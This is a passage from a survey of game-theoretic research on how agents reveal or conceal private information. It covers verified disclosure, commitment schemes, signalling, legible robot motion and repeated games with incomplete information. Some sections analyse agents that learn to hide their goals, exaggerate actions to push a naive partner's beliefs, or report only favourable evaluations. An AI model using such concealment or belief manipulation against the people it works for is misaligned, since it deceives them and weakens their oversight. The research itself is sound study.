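In their main example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could then attack.

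To illustrate why the strong country keeps the inspectors out, suppose the territory is worth 1, a strong Country 2 wins a war 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong Country 2 then expects 0.7 from war and a weak one 0.2. If there is only a one in five chance that Country 2 is strong, Country 1 does best to offer 0.2, which a weak country accepts and a strong one rejects. If a strong country proved its strength, Country 1 would raise its offer only to 0.7, which is no better for Country 2 than war. Country 1 would also know where to attack. If the attack reduces Country 2's payoff by another 0.3, disclosure leaves it with 0.4, so it stays silent and fights for an expected 0.7.

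Both countries would prefer a deal in which Country 2 admits the inspectors, Country 1 gives a strong opponent 0.75, and nobody attacks. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and Country 1 gets 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it expects from war. A weak Country 2 still gets 0.2 and can't pose as strong, because the inspectors would find out.

#### The assumptions and the theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton have each agent submit a binding device, which could be a computer program, that takes the other agents' devices as input. The device decides both what its owner does and to whom it reveals its type. They assume that the agents share a common prior, that each can prove its exact type or reveal nothing new, and that all can observe a trustworthy random signal, in case the agreement calls for a joint lottery. No third party has to collect the information or enforce a settlement. (Mediators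 that do so come up in a later section.)

In equilibrium, each device reveals its owner's type and carries out the agreed action if every other device is the agreed one. If one agent has submitted a different device, the other agents' devices reveal their owners' types to each other but not to that agent, and together choose the actions that keep its payoff as low as possible. They hide the types from it because it might escape the punishment if it knew them.

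With these devices, the agents can reach any feasible set of payoffs in which every type of every agent gets at least what it could secure under such punishment. That includes any efficient outcome, where nobody could gain without someone else losing, that meets this condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that every equilibrium of the game with devices satisfies the condition. Earlier work by Françoise Forges allowed binding devices but no proof of type, so agreements also had to ensure that no type had a reason to pose as another. Verified disclosure removes that restriction, which matters because in some bargaining problems no efficient agreement satisfies it.

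The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, but not how agents would choose among the many equilibria. The abstract devices cooperate only with the exact devices in the agreement, and would punish one that behaved identically but was written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that respond to what other programs do, though an agent may then gain slightly by deviating. They describe the framework as an upper bound on cooperation, and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires.

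### Agents that learn to bind themselves

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to use a simpler kind of commitment. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and accepts or rejects the whole set. If all accept, the environment forces them to carry out their proposals. Otherwise they all choose freely, so no agent ever has to bind itself while another stays free.

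The researchers' learning method accounts for how an agent's proposal affects the others' decisions to accept. In a prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. When they had no agreement, the probability that they cooperated fell to zero. Agents trained independently, without the commitment stage, settled on mutual defection. Agents that could offer each other payments also settled on mutual defection.

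In a harder game, both agents got 0 if they made the same choice. If they chose differently, one got 2 and the other got −1. No single-round agreement can benefit both, and the agents earned nothing when they could commit to only one round at a time. When they could commit to plans for several rounds, they learned to take turns getting the 2, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. In a separate game about contributing to a common fund, groups of two to ten agents accepted the joint proposal more than 99% of the time.

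The high rate of agreement was partly due to how the agents were trained. In the common-fund game, training penalised proposals that left any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement, so the agents weren't learning from their own rewards alone. The experiments show that agents can learn to make binding plans, which would help with the stag hunt. But every agent saw the full state of the game, so the experiments don't test whether agents would reveal private information.

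### What could an AI agent actually prove?

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes its two phases. The sender first combines its choice with some random data and sends the resulting string. Later it sends a key that lets the receiver check what the choice was. The scheme is *hiding* if the receiver can't feasibly work out the choice from the string alone, and *binding* if no key can reveal a different choice from the same string.

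A supplier's agent could seal its sales forecast before negotiations start and open it afterwards, proving that it hadn't changed the forecast in response to the shop's offers. This wouldn't prove that the forecast was honest, and sealing a plan wouldn't force the agent to follow it. The agent may also refuse to open the envelope. In the guessing game that Halpern and colleagues use as their example, a player who destroys the envelope loses. Agents need a similar rule, or a receiver that treats refusal as the worst case, as the buyer does with a missing certificate.

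A log kept outside an agent's control could prove what the agent did, but the agent might have done other things that the log doesn't cover. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one test, then privately runs more and reveals only the results it likes. No equilibrium gives the sender its full-commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run and the sender could gain from selective disclosure after the test that would be best under full commitment. An honest record of one evaluation may therefore be weak evidence if the agent could have run twenty and reported only that one. The sender itself would gain if it could prove that it ran no other tests.

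Source code seems to offer the strongest evidence of what a program will do, because it determines the program's behaviour. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two programs can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if each cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own. This fails if the programs differ even by a comment. An alternative is for each program to simulate the other and respond to what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines a leading design of this kind, which can recurse endlessly with more than two players and, even with two, can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's approach can. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews work in which simulation helps when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but can leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

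For an agent built on a language model, the relevant code would include the model's weights, its prompt and its tools. The other agent would need assurance that this was the version running, and even then it couldn't tell from the weights how the model would behave in a new situation. Many developers also don't want to expose these details, and the A2A protocol keeps them hidden by design.

Even perfect transparency wouldn't ensure cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers programs that can read all, some or none of each other's code. Every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game (one in which no player randomises) remains an equilibrium however much code the programs can read. So if both players in a prisoner's dilemma choose programs that always defect, neither gains by switching to another program, even when each program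 can read all of the other's code.

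## How do agents show or hide their intent through what they do?

An agent that can't prove what it wants can still show it by doing something that wouldn't be worthwhile if it wanted anything else. Michael Spence described this idea in a 1973 model of the job market. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able applicants find it easier to get a degree. If the extra pay is worth the effort of getting a degree only for able applicants, only they will get one. Employers can then treat a degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

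In the merging example, patient cars copied the flashing lights because flashing was free. Accelerating hard, however, uses fuel and wears the tyres. Suppose this cost, *c*, is the same for every car. If the highway car yields in response, a hurried car's payoff before the cost rises from −9 to 2, and a patient car's from 1 to 2. If *c* is between 1 and 11, accelerating hard is therefore worthwhile only for a hurried car, and the highway car can yield only to cars that do it. A signal can separate types that differ in what it costs them, as in Spence's model, or in what they gain from it, as here.

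Only the hurried car gives up payoff to signal, but both cars benefit. If *c* is 3, the hurried car ends up with −1 instead of −9, and the highway car's average payoff rises from 1.8 to 2.8. Much of the 3 that the hurried car gives up is wasted, since a manoeuvre with a *c* of 1.5 would also deter patient cars. A hurried car can't switch to that manoeuvre unless highway cars understand it, but they could work out what it means because a patient car would lose 0.5 by making it even if it got the gap.

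Signalling can also leave every sender worse off. If three merging cars in ten are hurried, the highway car yields to a car it knows nothing about, and every merging car gets a payoff of 2 without signalling. In another equilibrium, highway cars yield only to cars that accelerate hard. Hurried cars then lose *c* by signalling for a gap they would otherwise get without signalling, and patient cars get 1 instead of 2. Only the highway car gains, averaging 2.4 instead of 1. No merging car can avoid its loss on its own, because highway cars assume that any car that doesn't signal is patient.

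### Motion that is easy to read

Robots can often show their intent with less effort by adjusting a movement they have to make anyway. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied this in 2013 with robot arms that reach for objects. They called a movement *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. They measured legibility by the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part.

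The two can conflict. Imagine a robot hand with two cups 4 units ahead of it, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 units to the right, so that each is 5 units away. The robot wants the right-hand cup. The observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely and expects efficient movement, so for each unit the hand's movement would add to the shortest path to a cup, the observer divides that cup's odds by *e*, or about 2.7. The table shows what the observer believes after the hand has moved one unit.

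| First unit of movement | Total path to the right-hand cup | Probability the observer gives that cup |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | 5.00 | 0.69 |
| Directly to the right | 5.47 | 0.77 |
| Directly ahead | 5.24 | 0.50 |

Moving to the right first is less predictable but more legible, and it lengthens the path by 9%. Moving straight ahead hides the goal.

Like Spence's degree, the sideways movement is harder to justify for an agent that is faking. It adds 0.47 units to the path of a robot that wants the right-hand cup, but 1.66 units to the path of one that wants the left-hand cup. If either robot would travel up to 1 extra unit to convince the observer that it wants the right-hand cup, only the robot that does want it will move sideways. If either would travel up to 2 extra units, both will move sideways, and an observer who trusts the movement will make mistakes. Legible motion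 therefore works best between partners, who have no reason to fake a goal.

### Learning to share or hide a goal

To plan a legible movement, the robot needs a model of how the observer thinks. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, showed that an agent can learn such behaviour without that model. They trained an agent, Alice, who knew which of several goals carried a reward. A second agent, Bob, later had to infer that goal by watching her, but Alice trained without him.

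Instead, they added a term to her objective for how much her actions reveal. The term is the *mutual information* between goal and action, which is the average amount that seeing an action in a known state tells an observer about the goal. Write π_g(*a*|*s*) for the probability that Alice takes action *a* in state *s* when her goal is *g*, and π₀(*a*|*s*) for the average of those probabilities over all goals. The mutual information is then the average, over goals and the states she visits, of

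Σₐ π_g(*a*|*s*) log [π_g(*a*|*s*) / π₀(*a*|*s*)]

With two equally likely goals and base-2 logarithms, the result is 1 bit if Alice always goes left for one goal and right for the other. It is about 0.19 bits if she goes in the matching direction three times in four, and 0 if she goes straight up whatever her goal is.

Alice maximises her expected reward plus *β* times this quantity. A positive *β* rewards her for revealing the goal, and a negative one penalises her for it. The term also counts information that she will reveal later, so she learns to reach states where her next actions will reveal the goal or, if *β* is negative, hide it. A second version of the method measures what her positions reveal rather than what her actions reveal. It suits an observer who can see where a robot is but not what its motors are doing.

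#### What Alice and Bob did

The first test used a five-by-five grid with one possible goal in each top corner. Reaching the correct corner gave a reward of 1, and reaching the wrong one gave −1. With a positive *β*, Alice moved sideways at once, so her first step revealed the goal. With a negative *β*, she went up as far as she could before turning. Both routes are equally long on a grid, so she lost nothing by hiding the goal.

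Strouse and colleagues then fixed Alice's behaviour and trained Bob to reach the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice hid the goal than when she shared it, and Alice more often reached it first. When Alice's objective had no term for hiding or sharing the goal, she behaved like a random mixture of the two, and Bob's results were closer to those he got when she shared it. These figures come from the best of ten Bobs for each Alice, so they describe a fairly capable observer.

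In the second test, hiding her goal reduced Alice's reward in solo training. Alice and Bob each needed a key to get through one of two doors, and Bob started closer to the doors. If Alice fetched the key for the correct door, Bob saw which door it was and reached it first or at the same time in nearly every episode. She could also take a master key that fitted both doors but lay on a longer route. Alice trained without ever racing Bob, but with a negative *β* she learned to take the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob then won or tied much less than half the time.

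Unlike modelling an observer, this method can guarantee that Alice's goal stays hidden. If she behaves identically whatever her goal, no observer can infer it from watching her. The guarantee for sharing is weaker, because an observer may fail to decode her actions. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a clear signal from a reversed one. If Alice always started left when her goal was on the right, and vice versa, she would score a full bit while misleading anyone who took her moves at face value. In the grid, her reward for reaching the goal quickly discouraged this.

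Alice also has to know in advance whether Bob is a friend or a rival, since that determines the sign of *β*. The merging car's neighbour is neither, since hurried cars want it to recognise them and patient cars don't. (Concealment over many encounters, where each action may give a little more away, is a matter for the next section.)

### Planning for a partner that responds

Alice can't adapt to what Bob currently believes, because she has no model of him. In Li and colleagues' intent-demonstration game, by contrast, the informed agent has an explicit model of how its partners learn and respond, and uses it to plan.

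Let *xₜ* be the physical state at time *t*, such as everyone's position and speed, and *uₜ* the actions of all the agents. The informed agent's goal is θ, and θ̂ⱼ,ₜ is partner *j*'s estimate of it. The informed agent chooses its actions to minimise the weighted sum of task cost and belief error described earlier:

Σₜ [ρ₁ *c*(*xₜ*, *uₜ*; θ) + ρ₂ Σⱼ ‖θ̂ⱼ,ₜ − θ‖²]

where *c* is the cost of the task and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the weights.

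At every step, each partner treats its current estimate as the truth. It works out the equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that goal, and plays its own part. The same equilibrium gives it a prediction, π(*xₜ*; θ̂ₜ), of what the informed agent will do. When the actual action differs, the partner changes its estimate in the direction that would have made the prediction better:

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θ̂ₜ − α∇ ½‖*u*ₜ − π(*xₜ*; θ̂ₜ)‖²

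Here *u*ₜ is the informed agent's action alone, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the estimate, and α is the step size.

The algorithm first solves the game for each possible goal as though every agent knew that goal. It then finds the informed agent's best plan, treating the partners' responses and learning as part of the environment. This is a standard control problem if motion and learning are linear and costs are quadratic. Otherwise, the algorithm repeatedly solves a linear-quadratic approximation around its latest plan. Either way, the informed agent needs to know its partners' costs, starting estimates and learning rule. Li and colleagues list the last two requirements among the limits of their approach.

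#### How exaggeration teaches

An informed agent might exaggerate its action to bring its partner's estimate of the goal closer to the truth. Suppose an agent ordinarily takes an action equal to its goal. The true goal is 1, but the partner estimates 0 and so expects action 0. With a step size of 0.25, the partner's estimate moves a quarter of the way from 0 to the action it observes. The ordinary action, 1, moves the estimate to 0.25, while an exaggerated action, 2, moves it to 0.5.

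The paper's teaching policy has this form. In the one-number case it is

*u* = θ + β(θ − θ̂)

where β here sets the amount of exaggeration. With β = 1, the actions are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, and the exaggeration fades as the partner learns. After four steps the estimate is 0.94, compared with 0.68 under ordinary behaviour. (An intermediate line in the appendix has the opposite sign, which would make the first action 0 and teach the partner nothing.)

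How much the agent should exaggerate depends on how it weighs the task against its partner's error. If the penalty for departing from the ordinary action is (*u* − 1)² and the agent looks only one step ahead, it takes action 1 when it gives the error no weight and action 2 when it weights the error eight times as heavily as the task. If it gives weight only to the error, it takes action 4, which fully corrects the partner's belief in one step.

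The partner in this model is naive, since it interprets every action as ordinary behaviour. A partner that knew the teaching policy with β = 1 could infer from action 2 that the goal was 1 straight away. The naive learning rule accepts false lessons just as readily, and action −4 would convince this partner that the goal was −1. (A later section deals with agents that deceive learners deliberately.)

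#### What Li and colleagues prove

Their first proposition is that an informed agent in a linear-quadratic game can teach its partners quickly. If every component of the goal affects the agent's ordinary action, and the step size is small enough for the corrections to shrink the error, then there is a linear policy under which every partner's error falls by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The proof assigns all the weight to teaching.

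The proposition shows less about exaggeration than it may seem to, because its conditions already ensure that partners learn from ordinary behaviour at such a rate. In the one-number case, ordinary behaviour removes a quarter of the error at each step, and exaggeration with β = 1 removes half. With several partners, exaggeration can even keep one of them from learning. If one partner's estimate is 0 and another's is 2, action 2 improves the first estimate to 0.5 but leaves the second unchanged, because that partner expected this action. The ordinary action, 1, improves both estimates, to 0.25 and 1.75.

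According to the second proposition, an agent that puts no weight on teaching does at least as well as it would if everyone knew its goal. It does strictly better if a small change to its actions would lower its cost, after accounting for how its partners' estimates respond. The proof starts from the path the agents would follow with complete information. The informed agent could always take the same actions, and its partners would see what they expected and respond as before, so its best plan can't be worse.

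This argument works only if the partners' initial estimates are correct, a condition included in the latest version of the paper. Without it, the result can fail. For example, suppose the partner's action equals its estimate, and the informed agent's loss is the squared distance between that action and 1. With complete information, the partner chooses 1 and the loss is zero. If the partner's estimate starts at 0, the informed agent loses 1 on the partner's first action and cannot prevent this.

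If the partners already know the goal, the informed agent has nothing to demonstrate, so any gain must come from making their estimates wrong. Suppose the informed agent wants its partner at 1, but the partner goes only 80% of the way to where it thinks the agent wants it. With a correct estimate, the partner stops at 0.8. If the informed agent takes action 2, the estimate rises to 1.25 and the partner reaches 1. This is like the supplier's inflated forecast, but with actions instead of words. It works only because the partner assumes that actions reflect the real goal, so the proposition is better evidence that naive learners can be exploited than that honest demonstration helps.

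#### Robot arms, landers, cars and furniture

Li and colleagues simulated four tasks to compare their method with a passive informed agent, which acts as though everyone knew its goal while the others try to infer it.

In the first, two robot arms had to lift a pot. The informed arm was aiming for the right-hand handle, but its partner initially believed that it was aiming for the middle of the pot. When the informed arm was passive, its partner headed for the middle and switched to the correct handle at the last minute. With the new method, the partner learned faster even when the informed arm put little weight on teaching. With more weight, the informed arm exaggerated its movement to the right, and its partner went more directly to the opposite handle. When the weight on teaching was 100 times the weight on the task, the movements looked much like those of two fully informed arms.

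In the next two tasks, the objective counted only task performance. In one, a simulated pilot knew where it wanted to set down a lunar lander, but an autopilot that shared the controls did not. In the other, a simulated driver led two autonomous cars towards a lane that only the driver knew. Performance was measured by *regret*, which is how much worse an agent did than in a game where everyone knew the goal. In both tasks, the informed agent had lower regret with the new method than when it was passive.

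In the lander task, the autopilot's results improved too. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the pilot and autopilot have closer interests than the agents in other tasks. They describe the regret results as support for their second proposition, but that proposition compares the informed agent with one whose partners all know its goal, not with a passive agent. To test it directly, they would need to start the partners with correct estimates and check whether regret was zero or negative.

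The furniture task shows an informed agent leaving a wrong belief in place. A simulated person and a robot carried a table to a known destination, and only the person knew the preferred final angle. The table started at 0.6 radians, and the robot's initial belief about the preferred angle was centred on 0.1. The person cared only about the task. When the preferred angle was 1.1, the person corrected the robot's belief, and the task went better than with a passive person. When it was 0.3, the robot's belief approached the truth more slowly than with a passive person, yet the table reached the right angle faster and the person did better on their objective.

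Li and colleagues explain that the table was already close to the preferred angle of 0.3, so the person saved effort by getting on with the task. The direction of the error probably mattered too. A robot that believes the target is 0.1 still turns the table from 0.6 towards 0.3, but one that believes the target is 1.1 turns it the wrong way. An agent that teaches only when teaching serves its task will therefore correct the mistakes that hinder the task and may leave the rest. Its partner could then carry a false belief into the next task, where it might matter.

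The latest version of the paper adds experiments with physical robot arms. Li and colleagues report that the informed agent could still balance teaching against its task, including when its goal changed partway through. In the simulations, the agent plans with a correct model of how its partner learns, so they don't show how well the method would work with people, whose learning rule the robot would have to guess.

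### When both agents are learning

In the intent-demonstration game, one agent is fully informed, but when two cars meet on a road, usually neither knows the other's goal. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, the source of the earlier lane-merge simulation, extends the approach to this case.

The cars in that simulation could misjudge each other's aggressiveness when each assumed that the other was fully informed. In a simple case, each car's action equals its own aggressiveness minus its estimate of the other's. Both cars have an aggressiveness of 1, but car B still thinks car A's is 0, so B takes action 1. If A assumes that B already knows A's aggressiveness, it concludes that B's must be 2, since 2 − 1 = 1. If A allows for B's ignorance, it correctly concludes that B's is 1.

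In the paper's method, each car keeps two running estimates, one of the other car's goal and one of what the other car currently believes about its own. If both cars start with the same pair of estimates and know each other's learning rules, each can reproduce the other's beliefs exactly without exchanging messages. A car can also use the second estimate to detect when the other car has misunderstood its goal, and drive in a way that corrects the mistake.

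Cars from different manufacturers may not share their starting estimates or know each other's learning rules. The paper argues that a wrong starting estimate tends to matter less over time, whereas the error from treating a learner as fully informed persists throughout the interaction. The method can therefore tolerate some error in the starting estimate, but it still depends on a reasonable guess about how the other car learns.

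### Requests in words, evidence in moves

Agents that can both talk and act could use words and actions for what each does best. In *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this in a *shared-control game*, where two players take turns moving a single token through a maze. Each player sees different walls and can move the token only along that player's own paths. Both know the token's destination, and either can take several steps before handing over control.

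Before handing over to its partner, a player can mark a series of squares it would like the partner to visit. Chen and colleagues call this a *multi-step intent*. It is a request about the partner's plan, not the sender's own plan or the sender's goal, which both players know.

The software agent uses this request only to choose its moves. It gets a small bonus for entering each requested square. The bonus is largest for the last square and never exceeds the penalty for a single step. The agent therefore tends to follow the suggested path, but leaves it when it finds a sufficiently shorter way to the end. It learns about its partner's walls only from the partner's moves. At first it assumes each passage on the partner's side has a 0.5 probability of being open. When the partner moves right from a square, the agent becomes more confident that the way right is open and slightly less confident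 about the other directions. The change for unused directions is smaller because the partner may not have tried them.

In simulations on three mazes, agents that used the full request needed fewer steps than otherwise similar agents that ignored requests or used only the next square to break ties. In a separate comparison, agents that got a bonus only for the first requested square averaged 46.3 steps, and those that got it for the whole path averaged 44.2, which suggests that the length of the request contributed little. Much of the advantage over the tie-breaking agents may therefore come from giving requests more influence.

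Chen and colleagues also had 18 students play three rounds with each of three agents. The students reached the goal 18.5 percentage points more often with the multi-step agent than with a simple shortest-path agent, and 5.6 points more often than with the single-step agent. Each agent played 54 rounds, so the differences are ten rounds and three rounds, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The multi-step agent needed a median of 11.5 fewer steps than the single-step agent, but only 1.5 fewer than the shortest-path agent. The students rated it less frustrating and more satisfying than the other two.

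Some students who were stuck in a closed part of their maze used the channel in a way its designers hadn't planned, marking the squares around that part to tell the agent they were trapped. The agent could interpret these marks only as a request to visit those squares, because it drew its beliefs about walls from moves alone. That rule protects an agent from mistaken or misleading messages, but here the players shared a goal and the message was true. Students were also frustrated when the agent seemed to ignore the path they had marked. Chen and colleagues suggest adding natural language so that both players can clarify what they mean.

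## When does an informed agent do better by hiding what it knows?

An agent that acts on what it knows reveals some of it. If it will face the same opponent again, it has to weigh what it can gain now against what the opponent will learn. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the basic theory of this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015), they wanted a framework for repeated disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

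Their simplest model has two players with exactly opposed interests. Chance picks one of two games and tells only one player which it is. The two then play that game repeatedly. Both see every action, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs, because they might reveal which game was picked. The informed player tries to maximize its long-run average payoff, and the other player tries to minimize it.

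### An intruder and a patrol

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, presents three of Aumann and Maschler's examples. The first works as a variant of the earlier patrol game. Suppose valuables are in either the north store or the south store, with equal probability, and stay there every night. Only the intruder knows which store. Each night the intruder visits one store and the patrol guards one. The intruder gets 1 if it visits the right store while the patrol is at the other, and 0 otherwise. The patrol can tell afterwards where the intruder went, but not what it took.

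If they play for a single night, the intruder should go to the right store. The patrol guards that store half the time, so the game is worth 1/2 to the intruder. But if the intruder does this every night, the patrol knows the right store after the first night and guards it from then on, and the intruder gets nothing more. Over many nights, the intruder does better by ignoring its information and picking a store at random each night. It then visits the right store half the time and finds it unguarded on half of those visits, so it can average 1/4 per night indefinitely.

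A compromise doesn't help for long. Suppose the intruder goes to the right store with probability 3/4 on the first night. It earns 3/8 that night, which is 1/8 more than by choosing at random. But the patrol now gives a probability of 3/4 to the store the intruder visited. If the intruder reveals nothing more, it can average only 3/16 a night after that, which is 1/16 less than if it had also chosen at random on the first night. By the fourth night it has earned less in total than it would have by ignoring its information throughout.

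### What the informed player can secure in the long run

Let *p* be the probability that the uninformed player assigns to the first state, here that the valuables are in the north store. If the informed player ignores its information, the players are in effect playing the average of the two games, weighted by *p*. This is the *non-revealing game*, and its value is *u*(*p*). For the intruder, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 at *p* = 1/2 and 3/16 at *p* = 3/4.

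The informed player can also use its first move to change the opponent's belief, then ignore its information. By choosing how often to make each move in each state, it can split the prior as the prosecutor's disclosure rule did, and so secure the concave envelope of *u* at the prior. Unlike the prosecutor, it doesn't need a binding rule, because an optimal strategy in a zero-sum game secures its payoff even against an opponent who knows the strategy.

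Aumann and Maschler proved that the informed player can't secure more than this. It gains from its information only by acting differently in the two states, and the more its actions differ, the more they move the opponent's belief. Under Bayes' rule, the expected squared changes in *p* add up to at most *p*(1 − *p*), evaluated at the prior, however long the game lasts. In a long game the informed player must therefore nearly ignore its information at most stages. At those stages it can earn little more than *u* at the opponent's current belief. Since these beliefs average to the prior, the average of *u* can't exceed the envelope. Renault's version of the proof also limits the gain in a finite game. Over *T* nights, the intruder can average at most 1/√*T* more than 1/4, so it can't average more than 0.35 over 100 nights.

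In this proof, the opponent must know the informed player's strategy to update its beliefs correctly. Renault also gives a strategy for an opponent who doesn't know it, based on work by David Blackwell. The patrol keeps a tally for each store of what the intruder would have averaged so far if the valuables were there. It can calculate both tallies because it sees every action. When only one tally is above 1/4, the patrol guards that store. When both are, it picks a store at random, with probabilities proportional to how far each tally is above 1/4. In the long run, neither tally stays above 1/4, whatever the intruder does. The patrol never has to guess where the valuables are, so the intruder can't gain by misleading it.

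### Revealing everything, or only part

The other two examples have different payoffs. Each bracket in the table is a row the informed player can choose, and the numbers inside are that player's payoffs for each column the opponent can choose. The table's last three columns give long-run averages when the prior is 1/2.

| Game | Payoffs in state A | Payoffs in state B | Ignore the information | Reveal it fully | Best policy |
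|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (the intruder) | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Second | (0, 0), (0, −1) | (−1, 0), (0, 0) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | (4, 0, 2), (4, 0, −2) | (0, 4, −2), (0, 4, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second game, the informed player can avoid any loss by choosing the first row in state A and the second row in state B. This reveals the state at once, but the opponent cannot use the knowledge. Here *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the opponent is certain of the state and negative otherwise. The concave envelope is therefore 0 for every *p*, and the informed player should reveal everything.

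In the third game, the first column gives the informed player 4 in state A and 0 in state B, and the second column does the reverse. The third column gives 2 if the informed player's row matches the state and −2 if it doesn't. An opponent who knows the state chooses whichever of the first two columns gives 0. If the informed player ignores its information, the opponent chooses the third column, which then averages 0. So the informed player averages 0 whether it reveals everything or hides everything.

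The informed player can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least 1 by revealing only part of what it knows. It picks the first row with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, then repeats the chosen row for the rest of the game. If the opponent sees the first row, its probability for state A rises to 3/4. The three columns then give the informed player 3, 1 and 1 on average, so the opponent can't hold it below 1. If the opponent sees the second row, its probability for state A falls to 1/4, and the same minimum holds.

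The informed player has to reveal exactly the right amount. For beliefs *p* above 1/2, the second column gives it 4 − 4*p* and the third gives it 4*p* − 2. The two are equal at *p* = 3/4, and the opponent prefers the second column if the informed player reveals more than this and the third if it reveals less. The payoff *u*(*p*) is 4*p* up to 1/4, 2 − 4*p* from 1/4 to 1/2, 4*p* − 2 from 1/2 to 3/4, and 4 − 4*p* above 3/4. It has two peaks of height 1, and the envelope joins them with a flat line that passes above the prior.

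### More opponents, more secrets and smaller steps

An informed agent may have several opponents who can all see what it does. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2023) combines the first and third games. The informed player plays both at once against different opponents, and the hidden state is the same in both. Played separately, the first game is worth 1/4 and the third is worth 1. But the partial revelation that earns 1 in the third game also moves the other opponent's belief to 1/4 or 3/4, where the first game is worth only 3/16.

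Pahl proves that in some games, including this one, the informed player can still get the full total of 1.25 in equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the players follow a fixed sequence of actions that reveals nothing and punish anyone who departs from it. Other equilibria give the informed player less, down to 1.1875, so its payoff depends on which equilibrium all three players expect.

The long-run value may not exist when each player has a secret. In an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir that Renault reports, one player can secure only −1/4, while the other can only hold it down to 0, so each would rather respond to the other's strategy than have the other respond to its own. A similar gap can arise with one informed player if the payoff depends only on what happens in the very long run, such as whether the opponent takes an action infinitely often. In an example from *The Maxmin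 Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025), the informed player can secure the concave envelope, 1/4, but its opponent can't hold it below 1/2.

How fast an agent uses up its advantage also depends on how finely it can choose its actions. Sandomirskiy discusses a market in which one trader knows whether an asset is worth 0 or 1 and the other doesn't. Each round, both name a price, and the one with the higher price buys a unit from the other at that price. The game would be fair if neither knew the value, so the insider's profit comes entirely from its information. If the traders can name any price, the insider's total profit over *N* rounds grows in proportion to √*N*, so a hundred times as many rounds bring about ten times the profit. If prices have to move in fixed steps, the total never exceeds a certain limit, however long trading continues. This is because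 the insider can no longer profit from tiny price changes that reveal very little, and any profitable change reveals more, so its advantage soon runs out.

### When the hidden state changes

A secret that changes is worth more than one that stays the same, because what the opponent learned earlier goes out of date. Suppose that each night the valuables stay where they are with probability *s*, and otherwise move to the other store. If *s* is 1/2, the opponent can't infer anything about tonight's location from last night's visit, so the intruder can use its information fully and get an average of 1/2. If *s* is 1, the valuables never move and the intruder's average falls to 1/4.

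*Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (Bressaud and Quas, 2014) studies this game for the cases in between. Johannes Hörner and colleagues had already shown that the value is *s*/(4*s* − 1) when *s* is between 1/2 and 2/3, which gives 0.4 at 2/3. In that range, the intruder does best by using its information as much as it can without giving the patrol a reason to prefer either store. Suppose the patrol thinks the valuables are in the north store with probability 2/3. The intruder always goes to the south store if the valuables are there, but if they are in the north store, it goes north only half the time. Whichever store the patrol guards, the intruder succeeds with probability 1/3.

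Bressaud and Quas proved that this strategy remains optimal until *s* reaches about 0.719, and that it fails at a value just below 0.733. There is no simple cut-off, because the strategy is optimal again at one value near 0.759. The best way to hide a slowly changing secret is therefore hard to work out, even with two stores and two actions.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, give an algorithm for two-state games in which the players move at very short intervals and the state changes slowly. When the informed player reveals nothing, its opponent's belief drifts back towards the state's long-run odds. The informed player keeps hiding what it knows while its payoff at those beliefs is good enough. When the belief is about to enter a range where hiding gives it a low payoff, it reveals enough to keep the belief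 at the edge of that range or make it jump across. Its best strategy therefore alternates between hiding and revealing, whereas with a fixed state it can reveal everything it needs to in the first move.

### Keeping a pursuer guessing

A drone trying to hide its destination has to solve this problem while steering. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies contests in which an informed vehicle has a private target and an opponent tries to infer it. The informed vehicle's penalty at the end is its squared distance from the target minus the opponent's squared distance, and both sides are also penalized for steering effort. The vehicle therefore wants to finish close to the target with its opponent far away.

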